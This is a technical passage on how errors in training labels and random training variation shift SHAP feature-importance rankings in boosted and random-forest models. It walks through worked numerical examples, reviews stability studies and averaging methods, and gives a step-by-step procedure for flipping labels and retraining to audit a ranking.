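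Regression research offers stronger evidence that feature-dependent errors can change conclusions. Denteh and Nguimkeu (2025), in *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation*, studied enrollment in Ghana's national health insurance using a survey in which some people misreport their status. Standard estimates associated education, religion and ethnicity positively with enrollment, but two estimators that allow for misreporting gave negative associations. The corrected signs depend on assumptions about how people misreport, and they concern regression coefficients rather than SHAP values. Still, they suggest that label errors can reverse the direction of a feature's effect on the predicted outcome, which a ranking by mean absolute SHAP value wouldn't show.

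Denteh and Nguimkeu also prove that correcting only one kind of error doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. Interviewers in Ghana asked people who said they were insured to show their card, but asked for no proof from people who said they weren't. Such a check could make SHAP values less accurate. Suppose that 20% of people are insured in each of two equally large regions. In the first region, 40% of insured people deny it and 10% of uninsured people wrongly claim to be insured, so the errors cancel and the recorded rate is still 20%. The second region has no errors. Region then correctly gets a SHAP value of zero. Checking cards removes the false claims and lowers the recorded rate in the first region to 12%, so region now gets a SHAP value of −4 percentage points for people in the first region and +4 for people in the second.

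#### Errors that are equally likely in both directions

Feature-dependent errors can shift attribution between features even if positives and negatives with the same features have the same flip rate. Suppose that 90% of patients with a visible lesion on an X-ray have a disease, as do 10% of those without one. All the labels for sharp images are right, but 30% of those for blurry images are switched. The recorded disease rates with and without a lesion are then 90% and 10% for sharp images, and 66% and 34% for blurry ones. If half the patients have a lesion and, independently, half the images are blurry, the average recorded rate is 50% for both kinds of image. Yet blur has a SHAP value of plus or minus 6 percentage points for every patient, because it changes how much a lesion affects the recorded rate. The global importance of the lesion falls from 40 points to 28.

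No classification changes, because all four recorded rates stay on the correct side of 50%. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves more generally that the most probable class stays the same when flip rates depend on the features but not on the true class. An accuracy check could therefore miss a change in the SHAP values that remains even with unlimited data.

This pattern is plausible in practice. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites a finding that labels in standard chest X-ray datasets are noisiest for the oldest patients. If age is one of the model's features, it could receive credit in the same way as blur.

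Errors also tend to cluster among hard cases, where the true probability is near 50%. Menon and colleagues show that a broad class of such patterns preserves the order of the rows by risk, but the order of the features can still change. In the earlier example with two groups, if the labels in group 1 are all correct and 30% of those in group 2 are flipped, B's gap on the probability scale shrinks from 24 points to 10 while A's stays at 12, so A overtakes B. The four combinations remain in the same order of risk. When errors depend on the features, switching to the probability scale no longer guarantees that the feature ranking is preserved.

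### Numerical labels

For a numerical outcome, suppose the recorded label is the true value y plus an error u. A model trained with squared error learns the average label for each combination of features, which with unlimited data is

$$E[y \mid x] + E[u \mid x]$$

If the errors average zero for every combination of features, the second term is zero, and the model learns the same function as with perfect labels. This holds even if the errors are much larger for some rows than for others. For example, labels from a scale that reads up to 3 kg too high or too low, equally often in each direction, leave the ideal model and its SHAP values unchanged.

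Errors in 0/1 labels usually can't average out this way, because a wrong label is always too low for a positive and too high for a negative. Under symmetric noise, the average error is e(1−2q(x)), which is zero only where q(x) is 50%. Meyer and Mittag make the same contrast for regression, where errors in the outcome cause no bias in some well-known cases but can cause pronounced bias when the outcome is binary.

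When errors in numerical labels depend on the features, SHAP gives those features credit for the errors, as it did with the missed diagnoses. If one of two equally busy clinics has a scale that reads 2 kg too high, the clinic feature gets a SHAP value of +1 kg for that clinic's patients and −1 kg for the other's. If both clinics' scales read 2 kg too high, only the baseline changes. Similarly, if everyone reports 90% of their true income, all SHAP values shrink by 10% and the ranking stays the same. If only the self-employed underreport, employment status gains credit.

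Zero-mean errors are harmless only if the model predicts the average of the label on its original scale. Many analysts instead train on the logarithm of a skewed outcome such as cost. If a true cost of 100 is recorded as 50 or 150 with equal probability, the average logarithm corresponds to a cost of about 87, whereas errors of the same size around a true cost of 1,000 give about 999. The noise therefore exaggerates differences among low costs, which can increase the importance SHAP assigns to features that separate cheap cases from very cheap ones.

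### Random variation in a finite sample

With finite data, the SHAP values also depend on which rows happen to have wrong labels, so retraining on altered labels adds random variation that differs from one set of flips to the next. More data reduces this variation but not the systematic shift described so far, which is the same on average for a given error pattern.

Even symmetric noise, which causes no systematic change in the ranking on the probability scale, makes the ranking less reliable in a finite sample. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 patients, half of them positive, and four independent features that each divide the patients in half. The true risk differs by 30 percentage points between smokers and nonsmokers, by 8 points between high and low blood pressure, by 6 points between low and high exercise, and not at all by birth month. The model estimates each difference with a standard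 error of about 1 point. Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the differences to 18, 4.8 and 3.6 points, but the standard error remains about 1 point. The chance that a new dataset of the same size puts two of the features in the wrong order changes as follows:

| Wrong order | True labels | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure above smoking | practically never | practically never |
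| Exercise above blood pressure | 8% | 20% |
| Birth month above exercise | 0.002% | 1.1% |

Blood pressure and exercise swap ranks most often because their effects are nearly equal. How often they swap depends on the difference between those effects, which shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, not on the size of either one.

Exercise is also at risk because its effect is weak. Global importance averages absolute SHAP values, so even a feature with no effect gets a positive score from chance differences. Birth month, which has no effect, has an expected importance of about 0.4 points, and flipping labels doesn't lower it. Flipping labels does lower the importance of exercise from 3 points to 1.8, which is closer to birth month's score. Smoking falls from 15 to 9 but stays far above it.

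*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes this effect of random label noise as reduced sample efficiency, meaning that a model needs more data to perform equally well. For outcomes that are about evenly balanced, the formulas imply that keeping the same reliability takes 1/(1−2e)² times as many rows, because the effects shrink by a factor of 1−2e and standard errors fall with the square root of the number of rows. That is 1.6 times as many rows at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

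Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, took 1,000 rows in which one of two features fully determined the label, inverted some of the labels, and trained shallow decision trees on the result. When the two features were independent, the important one had 100% of the total importance with no labels inverted, 100% with a quarter inverted and 39% with half inverted. When the features had a correlation of 0.1, the shares were 100%, 99% and 0%. Inverting half the labels makes them random, so the ideal model would give both features zero importance, and any split between them is due to chance. These are the trees' own importance scores rather than SHAP values, and the models are not boosted, but the results match what the formulas predict.

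Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, computed SHAP values for random forests, which average many trees instead of adding them in sequence as gradient boosting does. In one experiment, only one of five features affected the outcome, whose probability was 0.5−ρ for one value of that feature and 0.5+ρ for the other. The researchers varied ρ, generated new labels each time without changing the feature values, and retrained. Flipping a fraction e of the labels at random multiplies ρ by 1−2e, so lowering ρ from 0.3 to 0.15 has the same effect as flipping a quarter of them. Irrelevant features with many distinct values gained importance because they offer more candidate splits and so more chances to fit random variation. In another experiment, with 2,000 rows, 5 relevant features and 45 irrelevant ones, the relevant feature had the higher SHAP importance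 in only 82% of pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant feature.

Zhu and colleagues also give an example of a near-tie in a single decision tree for diabetes. For one patient, the SHAP values of glucose and BMI had magnitudes of 0.137 and 0.130. The researchers held the tree's splits fixed and calculated how far each magnitude could move if the training data contained two more patients with unknown labels. Glucose could range from 0.133 to 0.141 and BMI from 0.122 to 0.135. These ranges overlap, so either feature might come first, but age couldn't rise above 0.073, so glucose and BMI would remain the two largest.

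Two features' ranges can overlap even when their order cannot change, because the two extremes may require different labels for the extra patients. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend directly calculating the range of the difference between the two SHAP values. In a boosted model, a changed split can also suddenly shift credit between two nearly tied features.

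## How much SHAP rankings vary when the labels are left alone

Retraining a boosted model on the same labels can change its SHAP ranking if the random seed, the sampled rows or the tree depth changes. If the second and third most important features swap places after an analyst flips 5% of the labels, the flips may not be the cause, because the features might have swapped anyway. To judge the effect of wrong labels, the analyst therefore has to compare the ranking changes after flipping with those that occur when the labels stay the same and only the seed or the sampled rows change.

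### Why boosting can concentrate credit on one feature

Much of this variation involves correlated features. A tumor's radius, perimeter and area carry nearly the same information, so a tree can split on any of them with little effect on its predictions. Caraker and colleagues argue that boosting reinforces this arbitrary choice, an effect they call first-mover bias. If the first tree splits on radius, it removes part of the signal that radius and perimeter share. In their account, the remaining errors give radius a slight advantage, so later trees tend to split on it again, and over hundreds of trees it ends up with most of the group's SHAP importance. With another seed, the first tree might have split on perimeter, and perimeter would have ended up with most of the importance instead.

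Their algebra supports this only partly. They take two features, A and B, with correlation ρ, and an outcome equal to A plus noise. Each boosting step fits a straight line to one feature and adds a fraction η of it to the model. After a first step on A, the gains available from the remaining error are

$$\text{Gain}(A) = (1-\eta)^2, \qquad \text{Gain}(B) = \rho^2(1-\eta)^2$$

At a correlation of 0.9, A's gain is 1.23 times B's after the first step, so the second step uses A again. But the ratio was the same before the first step, because A is the real cause in this example. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that if A and B matter equally, a step on A makes B the better choice next, and the two features alternate. The third tree in the two-flip example used B for a similar reason. Caraker and colleagues attribute the concentration in real XGBoost models to things the algebra leaves out, such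 as threshold splits, trees with several levels, and random column sampling, which can put one feature ahead by chance. The case for first-mover bias therefore depends on their experiments.

### Tests of tree count and correlation

In the most direct test, Caraker and colleagues used a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. They added trees to a single model and tracked how much of the group's importance went to its leading feature. That share rose steadily with the number of trees, but it stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values.

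To compare whole rankings, they trained each kind of model 50 times and computed the global SHAP importances, I, after each run. Their stability measure is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs:

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r<r'} \rho_S\bigl(I^{(r)}, I^{(r')}\bigr)$$

R is the number of runs, and 50 runs give 1,225 pairs. The Spearman correlation ρ_S between two rankings is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

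The simulated data had 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. The outcome was a linear function of the features plus noise, and features in the same group had equal effects. The "tuned single model" below is the most accurate of 30 models with different hyperparameters (training settings such as tree depth), which is close to what analysts usually do. The very large model has about 15,000 trees. The "seed average" averages the SHAP values of 30 models that differ only in their random seeds, and DASH is the researchers' averaging method.

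| Correlation within groups | Tuned single model | Very large model | Seed average | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

Both kinds of single model become less stable at high correlations, while the averages do not. The tree-count test is better evidence of first-mover bias than the very large model's poor results, which Caraker and colleagues treat as strong evidence because all of that model's trees belong to one sequence. The very large model is also the least stable at zero correlation, when no features compete for the same signal. Its gap to the seed average is 0.020 there and 0.040 at a correlation of 0.9, so about half of the larger gap probably has another cause. Overfitting is a likely cause,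 since the model's prediction error was higher than the tuned single model's (0.733 against 0.613 at a correlation of 0.9).

All the stabilities in the table are high, partly because the groups differ widely in their effects, which makes them easy to rank. How stable the rankings appear also depends heavily on the measure. At a correlation of 0.9, the tuned single model's rankings had a stability of 0.958, but the average overlap in their top five features was only about 0.55.

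Each simulated run used newly generated rows, so these figures combine variation from the data with variation from training. To separate the two, Caraker and colleagues paired each of seven datasets with each of seven training seeds. For the tuned single model, training and model selection accounted for 41% of the variation in importance and the data for 38%, while neither alone explained the rest. DASH reduced the training part by 86% but the data part by only 31%. Labels are part of the data, so averaging over models can't be expected to remove the effects of wrong labels.

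On real datasets, the researchers kept the rows fixed and changed only the seeds. The largest effect was on a breast cancer dataset with 30 tumor measurements, in which 21 pairs of features had correlations above 0.9. The tuned single model's stability there was 0.376, compared with 0.862 for the seed average and 0.925 for DASH. On California housing data, which has eight features and milder correlations, the tuned single model reached 0.969 and DASH 0.978.

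The breast cancer figure of 0.376 reflects variation from model selection as well as from the randomness of training. The researchers picked the best of 30 models afresh in each run, so the hyperparameters could change between runs. When they picked from 200 models instead, stability fell to 0.339, which they attribute to the selected model varying widely between runs. The ranking would probably be more stable if an analyst fixed the hyperparameters and changed only the seed.

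### What averaging achieves and what it costs

In DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), an analyst trains 200 XGBoost models with random hyperparameters, using only 10% to 50% of the features for each tree. The analyst keeps the models with validation scores close to the best, selects up to 30 that differ most in how they rely on the features, and averages their SHAP values.

Averaging works because independent models make different arbitrary choices. Suppose features A and B are interchangeable, and each model gives 10 points of importance to one of them at random. Over 25 models, each feature's average will be about 5 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Adding more trees to a single model doesn't have this effect, because each new tree depends on the earlier ones. On the simulated linear data, models that differed only in their seeds were independent enough that averaging them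 worked as well as DASH.

However, averaging doesn't settle which of two interchangeable features comes first. One set of 25 models might give A 5.2 points and B 4.8, and the next set might reverse them. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that a ranking of such features can't be faithful (reflect the model it describes), stable (survive retraining) and complete (order every pair of features) all at once. If one good model relies more on A and another relies more on B, a faithful and complete ranking must put A first for one model and B first for the other, so it can't be stable. Reporting A and B as tied avoids this conflict. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

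For features that do differ, the same paper gives a formula for the number of models to average:

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here Δ is the average gap in importance between two features and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough, but if it is a tenth of σ, the analyst needs 271. If the gaps are normally distributed, the constant 2.71 corresponds to a 5% chance of ranking the two features in the wrong order. Caraker and colleagues also say that averaging at least 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1%. Under the same assumption, this is true only if Δ is at least about half of σ.

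Averaging takes more computing time. In the simulations, one run took 44 seconds for the tuned single model, 140 for DASH and 234 for the seed average. Because SHAP values are linear, averaging them over several models gives exactly the SHAP values of the models' average output, provided all calculations use the same background rows. If a bank deploys only one of those models, that model's ranking could differ from the average one. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend using DASH to audit a deployed model, not to replace it.

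Averaging can also shift credit to irrelevant features. In another simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9, but only one affected the outcome. The irrelevant feature received 6.8% of the importance in the tuned single model, 7.4% in the seed average and 8.9% in DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%. Averaging improves stability less when the outcome depends on nonlinear effects and interactions. On nonlinear data with a correlation of 0.9, stability was 0.811 for the tuned single model, 0.857 for the seed average and 0.887 for DASH. Caraker and colleagues suggest that the models learn different interactions and that averaging doesn't cancel those differences.

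### Resampling the rows

*RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on variation caused by the choice of training rows. Its example is a leukemia dataset of 72 samples and 7,129 gene measurements. Models trained on three different splits of the data all classified their test samples perfectly, but their three most important genes differed.

Their method is a bootstrap. The analyst draws as many rows as the dataset contains, with replacement, so that about 63% of the original rows appear at least once. The analyst then trains a model on this sample, computes SHAP values for the rows left out, and adds up the absolute values for each feature. After many repetitions, the score for feature j is

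$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where P₀ is the share of repetitions in which the feature's total was zero, m is the median of its nonzero totals and s is the standard deviation of all its totals. A feature scores highly if models use it often, give it a large total and give it a similar total each time.

RoSHAP penalizes interchangeable features more than averaging does. Suppose again that each model gives 10 points to either A or B at random. A and B each have P₀ = 0.5, m = 10 and s = 5, so each scores 10. A third feature, C, which always gets about 5 points, with a standard deviation of 1, scores 25. Simple averaging would give all three features about 5 points. A feature can therefore have a low RoSHAP score because it shares its information with another feature rather than because it is unimportant.

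Xiang and colleagues tested the method with XGBoost on simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, of which only 10 were true signals. In a single ordinary run, signals ranked first through fourth, but the strongest signal received no credit. The researchers count four signals in the top 12, although their table also lists a fifth in 12th place. With 1,000 resamples, the strongest signal ranked first and eight of the ten signals were in the top 12. Ten resamples also placed eight signals in the top 12 and took about a hundredth of the computation.

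The single run behind this contrast looks atypical. The strongest signal received a nonzero total in all 1,000 resamples, so a run that gives it no credit should be rare. One run also can't show how often single runs fail, so a comparison with the average result of many single runs would be fairer.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, changed the rows and the seed together. They used 47 features to predict whether medical shipments would go by air or by truck and ship, and retrained each model 20 times. For gradient boosting, the top-five sets from two runs had an average overlap of 0.80 (the number of shared features divided by the number in either set). Over all 47 features, the average Spearman correlation was lower, between 0.76 and 0.79 for the two tree-based models they tested, because many features had almost no importance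 and changed places at random. In the simulations by Caraker and colleagues, by contrast, the top five varied most because the leading features were interchangeable. Balfaqih and Arief used scikit-learn's boosting program and estimated SHAP values by sampling, on a different set of 100 test rows each time, so some of the variation may come from the explanations and not from the models.

### Earlier tests with new seeds, new settings and noisy features

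Yasodhara, Asgarian and colleagues compared SHAP with gain-based importance for XGBoost, another boosting program and random forests in *On the Trustworthiness of Tree Ensemble Explainability Methods* (2021). They retrained the models after adding random noise to the features, changing the seed or repeating the hyperparameter search. SHAP was usually at least as stable as gain. On a forest fire dataset, low noise in the features reduced the average Spearman correlation with the original ranking to about 0.5 for SHAP and 0.2 for gain, while new hyperparameters reduced it to about 0.9 and 0.6. On a finance dataset with 892 features, both correlations were 0.2 or less after low noise was added.

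Yasodhara and colleagues also found that changing only the seed can make a ranking look more stable than it is. They generated 1,000 rows with ten redundant, equally predictive features and trained XGBoost with 30 different seeds. The first column received all the importance every time. By default, XGBoost samples neither rows nor columns, so the seed has little effect, and column order can decide ties between features. The researchers used XGBoost's built-in importance, but SHAP would show the same result, because a feature that no tree uses has a SHAP value of zero. Shuffling the columns partly broke the pattern. An analyst who gets identical rankings from different seeds should therefore check whether the seed affects the model.

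Meyer, Ley and colleagues (*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, 2023) mainly studied neural networks, but also retrained tree models on a loan dataset after adding noise to its features. They checked whether the five largest SHAP values for individual applicants still belonged to the same features and had the same signs. Shallower decision trees gave more stable explanations when the noise was small. In random forests, the effect of depth was mixed. For XGBoost, they varied λ instead of depth. Higher λ made the SHAP results more stable, which fits the earlier deduction that λ reduces the influence of small leaves. Meyer and colleagues call these results preliminary.

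### Intervals without retraining

The ranges for glucose and BMI in the earlier diabetes example came from Zhu and colleagues' interval-valued SHAP method, which, without retraining the model, estimates how fragile SHAP values are. The method keeps a tree's splits fixed and adds a few imaginary rows with unknown labels to its leaves. If a leaf holds N rows, n of them positive, and m imaginary rows are added, its predicted probability can be anywhere from n/(N+m) to (n+m)/(N+m). For each feature, the method finds the placements of the imaginary rows that give the lowest and highest SHAP values.

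To check the intervals, Zhu and colleagues retrained models on 100 bootstrap samples and recorded the range of each SHAP value. Across four datasets, the average Spearman correlation between interval width and bootstrap range was between 0.80 and 0.92 for random forests, but only between 0.36 and 0.57 for single trees. Fixed splits may explain the weaker result, since retraining can change a single tree's structure completely, while a forest averages over many structures.

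Zhu and colleagues develop and test the method only for decision trees and random forests, not yet for boosting, although they mention XGBoost in their general formula for a sum of trees. In a boosted model, changing one leaf would also change the errors that later trees fit, so the leaves of different trees can't be varied separately.

The method varies the labels of the imaginary rows but doesn't test the effect of errors in the existing labels. In a leaf with 20 positives among 60 rows, adding one imaginary row gives a probability between 32.8% and 34.4%, depending on its label. If one existing label might be wrong instead, the range is about twice as wide, from 31.7% to 35%.

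### Why these changes don't test the labels

The ways of retraining a model described above change different things:

| Change | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | Random sampling of rows and columns during training, if the analyst has turned it on | The dataset and the hyperparameters |
| Resampled rows | Which rows the model learns from, and how often each appears | The features and label of each row |
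| New hyperparameters | Tree depth, learning rate and similar settings | The dataset |
| Noise in the features | Feature values | The labels |

In every case, each row keeps its recorded label, even if that label is wrong. In the earlier example of medical records that miss more cases among people who rarely see a doctor, a model trained with any seed or any reasonable hyperparameters will tend to give visit frequency false importance. Bootstrap samples contain missed cases in about the same proportion as the full dataset, so models trained on 1,000 of them would tend to show the same false importance, and the ranking could be almost perfectly stable even though it is wrong.

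Resampling comes closest to testing the labels, because a ranking that depends on a few mislabeled rows may change when a sample leaves them out. But each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the rows, most of them correctly labeled, and the analyst can't tell which omission changed the ranking. Leaving out a mislabeled row also differs from correcting it, because a missed case that is left out no longer counts as a negative but doesn't count as a positive either.

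## How to alter the labels and retrain the model

To find out how much a SHAP ranking depends on the labels, an analyst has to change some of them, retrain the model and compare the rankings. One altered model isn't enough, because a different set of flips might have had a different effect. The full check goes as follows:

1. Train the reference model on the recorded labels. Save its hyperparameters, its number of trees and its SHAP values.
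2. Choose a way of altering the labels and several levels, such as 2%, 5% and 10%.
3. Make a fresh copy of the recorded training labels and alter it at one of these levels.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the altered copy, with the same rows, features and hyperparameters.
5. Compute SHAP values for the same rows as before, with the same background data and output scale. Keep the signed value for every row as well as the global importances.
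6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times at each level, with new random flips each time.
7. For comparison, retrain equally often on the recorded labels and on shuffled labels.

With three levels and 50 runs of each kind, this requires 250 models in addition to the reference model. If each takes ten seconds, the whole check takes about 42 minutes.

Using only a few runs can hide a problem. Suppose that flipping 5% of the labels pushes a feature out of the top five in 20% of runs. An analyst who does five runs has about a one-in-three chance of never seeing this happen, while with 20 runs the chance is about 1%. To make flip rates easier to compare, the analyst can give each row one random number between 0 and 1 and flip its label whenever the number is below the flip rate. Every label flipped at 5% is then also flipped at 10%.

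### What to hold fixed

The rows explained with SHAP should come from outside the training set. A boosted model can fit individual wrong labels, so SHAP values for training rows would partly reflect the labels the analyst flipped.

The choice of background rows also affects SHAP values. Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network 20 times, each time with different random background rows. They found reversals in 11% of feature pairs with 50 background rows and in 4% with 200. They estimated the SHAP values by sampling, so these percentages could be lower for TreeSHAP. Setting feature_perturbation and model_output explicitly in SHAP's TreeExplainer guards against accidentally changing the method or scale.

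Some settings depend on the labels, which is easy to overlook. For imbalanced data, XGBoost's parameter guide suggests setting scale_pos_weight, the extra weight on positives, to the number of negatives divided by the number of positives. With 50 positives among 1,000 rows, that is 19. If flips raise the number of positives to 140, it drops to 6.1. If the weight stays at 19, every negative flipped to positive also counts 19 times.

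Keeping such settings fixed isolates the labels' effect on the trees, while recomputing them shows what an analyst given the altered data would have found. Features computed from the labels must always be recomputed, because otherwise they would carry information about the original labels into the new model.

The main runs should keep the reference hyperparameters, because a new search would add variation. But settings that suit the recorded labels may be too flexible for noisier ones. A tree depth of 8, for example, might let the model fit many of the flipped labels. At the higher noise levels, it is therefore worth repeating some altered-label and same-label runs with a new search. If the ranking changes a lot under fixed settings but not after retuning, the likely cause is overfitting that an analyst would have removed by tuning.

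### Early stopping on altered labels

Early stopping relies on validation labels, so the analyst must decide whether to alter those too. Altering them at the same rate simulates a dataset with errors throughout, which is the usual situation. Leaving them unaltered simulates a project with a carefully checked validation set. The analyst can instead fix the number of trees to match the reference model, but training may then continue long after early stopping would have ended it, and the model may fit more of the flipped labels.

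Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove that under symmetric noise, altered and unaltered validation labels favor the same model if the criterion is accuracy and the validation set is very large. With two classes, a model with a true error rate R has an error rate on the altered labels of

$$\tilde R = (1-2e)\,R + e$$

so the model with the lowest R also has the lowest R̃, provided that e is below one half. They also prove that no other kind of noise guarantees this. In one of their examples, with 42% pair noise, the decision-tree depth that did best on altered validation labels was 18% less accurate on correct labels than the best depth. Their neural networks did much better. In 93% of the settings they tested, stopping on noisy labels worked about as well as stopping on clean ones.

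*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues more optimistically that a small noisy validation set is reliable for early stopping. Its argument is that maximizing accuracy on noisy labels leads toward the best possible classifier, but early stopping can only choose among the models that one training run produces.

Both works assume that accuracy decides when to stop training, but XGBoost uses log loss by default for 0/1 labels. With log loss, the choice of validation labels matters even under symmetric noise. Suppose one model gives every row whose correct label is 1 a probability of 90%, and a later model gives these rows 99%. On correct labels, the log losses for these rows are 0.11 and 0.01, so training would continue. If 10% of their validation labels are flipped, the losses become 0.33 and 0.47, and training would stop at the earlier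 model.

### Random flips and class balance

The same nominal noise level can affect the labels very differently depending on the scheme, especially when positives are rare. The table shows the average result of several schemes for 1,000 rows with 50 positives. The last column gives the log-odds gap that a model with unlimited data would learn from the altered labels for a feature that raises the true risk from 2% to 20%. The gap under the true labels is 2.51.

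| Scheme | Labels changed | Recorded positives | False positives | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 10% of all labels | 100 | 140 | 95 | 0.98 |
| Flip 10% of positives | 5 | 45 | 0 | 2.48 |
| Flip 10% of negatives | 95 | 145 | 95 | 1.07 |
| Swap 10% of positives with as many negatives | 10 | 50 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Shuffle all labels | 95 | 50 | 47.5 | 0 |

Flipping 10% of the labels in each class nearly triples the number of recorded positives, and 68% of the recorded positives are then false. Few real registers of a rare disease are that inaccurate. If the ranking collapses under this test, the analyst learns little about the effect of realistic errors.

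One-sided flips are more realistic when errors mostly go in one direction, as with missed diagnoses. In *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022) trained XGBoost and other classifiers to judge the quality of pulse recordings. They used random flips to imitate tired annotators and one-sided flips to imitate annotators biased about one class. About 30% of the training recordings were bad, so flipping 10% of the good ones changed more than twice as many labels as flipping 10% of the bad ones. They therefore also compared the schemes by the number of labels flipped.

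Swapping labels keeps the share of positives constant. Pau, Perniciano and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Feature Selection Robustness on Class Noisy Data*, used this scheme to test methods for selecting features, so that a change in class balance wouldn't affect the results. They turned a fraction noiseP of the numP positives into negatives and an equal number of negatives into positives:

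$$\text{labels changed} = 2 \cdot \text{noiseP} \cdot \text{numP}$$

The share of all labels this changes depends on the class balance. In their dataset of news articles about earnings, with 2,877 positives among 9,598 training rows, a noiseP of 10% changed 6% of the labels. In a dataset of the same size with 538 positives, it changed 1%.

Even the share of labels changed can be misleading. In the table, shuffling destroys the whole relationship between features and outcome, yet it changes fewer labels than 10% symmetric flips because most negatives receive another negative's label. An analyst should therefore report the flip rate for each class and the number of false positives along with the overall share.

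### Flips that follow a pattern

To imitate errors in hard cases, the analyst can flip labels more often where the model is uncertain. For example, the flip rate could be 1.2p(1−p), where p is the predicted probability. The chance of a flip is then 30% for a row with p = 0.5, 11% for p = 0.9 and 1% for p = 0.99. Each p should come from cross-validation, which predicts every row with a model trained without that row, because the reference model has already fitted the row's label. This scheme assumes that cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the people who recorded the labels. That assumption can fail if, for instance, doctors had information that isn't among the features.

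Other patterns require a hypothesis about who gets wrong labels. In the earlier example of medical records, the analyst could turn 50% of the positives among infrequent visitors into negatives, but only 10% of those among frequent visitors. A second set of runs should flip the same number of positives regardless of how often the person visits. If the 50 positives include 25 infrequent and 25 frequent visitors, both sets flip 15 labels per run on average. If visit frequency rises in the ranking only in the first set, the rise is due to the pattern of the errors rather than their number.

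When a cut-off determines the label, the analyst can move the cut-off, for example by defining hypertension as 130 mmHg or higher instead of 140. Each definition produces one set of labels, so repeated runs have to change the seed or resample the rows instead of flipping different labels. A changed feature ranking doesn't necessarily mean the attributions are unstable, because the new outcome includes milder cases and different features may predict it.

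To test measurement error instead of a new definition, the analyst can add random error to the recorded measurement and then apply the original cut-off. If the error has a standard deviation of 5 mmHg and the cut-off is 140, a patient at 138 has a 34% chance of becoming a case, a patient at 130 has a 2% chance and a patient at 110 has practically no chance. The changed labels therefore cluster near the cut-off, which they don't do with random flips. The analyst needs only an estimate of how much repeated readings vary.

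### Noise in numerical labels

For numerical outcomes, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the outcome's is a very mild test of whether the SHAP ranking is stable. Variances add, and 0.1² is 0.01, so the noise raises the variance of the labels by only 1%. If the model explains 80% of the variance in the outcome, the unexplained part grows from 20% to 21% of the original variance. The noise also averages zero, so it causes no systematic shift in a model trained with squared error. To double the unexplained variance in this example, the noise would need a standard deviation of 45% of the outcome's.

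Rare but large errors are a harder test. If costs average 100 with a standard deviation of 50, and a misplaced decimal point multiplies 1% of them by ten, the variance of the labels rises about fivefold. In experiments with boosted trees, Brophy and colleagues replaced some labels with random values between the smallest and largest in the data. This is also harsh, and can be extreme for a skewed outcome. If most costs are below 1,000 but one is 100,000, the average replacement is about 50,000.

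The analyst can also imitate a suspected systematic error, for example by adding 2 kg to one clinic's labels to reproduce the effect of the miscalibrated scale described earlier.

### Choosing realistic levels

The best guide to the level of noise is a validation sample, a random selection of rows whose labels an expert checks against better evidence. The results need converting before use, because the share of recorded positives that are false is not the flip rate for negatives. Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 rows with 500 recorded positives. The expert checks 200 recorded positives and finds 20 false ones, then checks 200 recorded negatives and finds 2 missed cases. Scaled up, that is 50 false positives among the 500 recorded positives and 95 missed cases among the 9,500 recorded negatives. There are therefore 545 true positives, and the flip rates are

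$$e_1 = \frac{95}{545} = 17\%, \qquad e_0 = \frac{50}{9455} = 0.5\%$$

The estimate of e₁ is very uncertain because it depends on just two missed cases. The 95% confidence interval for the share of missed cases among recorded negatives runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which corresponds to an e₁ from 2.5% to 43%. The analyst should test several values of e₁ across that range or check more recorded negatives.

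Disagreement between annotators can also help in choosing a noise level. Ding and colleagues had five annotators label the same 100 recordings and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With 30% bad recordings, two annotators would agree by chance 58% of the time, so a kappa of 0.87 means that they disagreed on about 5.5% of recordings. If each annotator errs independently at a rate e, they disagree at a rate of 2e(1−e), so e is about 2.8%. The lowest noise level in the experiments was 10%, more than three times as high. But annotators who share a misunderstanding make the same mistakes without disagreeing, so the true error rate could be higher.

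Without a second set of labels, the analyst can try to estimate the label noise from the model's behavior. Eisenbürger and colleagues adapted the area under the margin (AUM) method to XGBoost. For each row, the method subtracts the model's highest score for any other class from its score for the recorded class, averages the difference over several training rounds, and flags the row if the average is negative. On a dry bean dataset with symmetric noise, the share of flagged rows was close to the actual noise rate. The method was less good at identifying which rows were mislabeled. On Covertype with 30% pair noise, only about 58% of the rows it first flagged were mislabeled.

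Such estimates are most plausible when the features almost determine the outcome, as they do for beans. If every patient in a group has a 30% risk of a disease, a good model predicts "no disease" for all of them, so AUM would flag the 30% who fell ill even if every label were correct.

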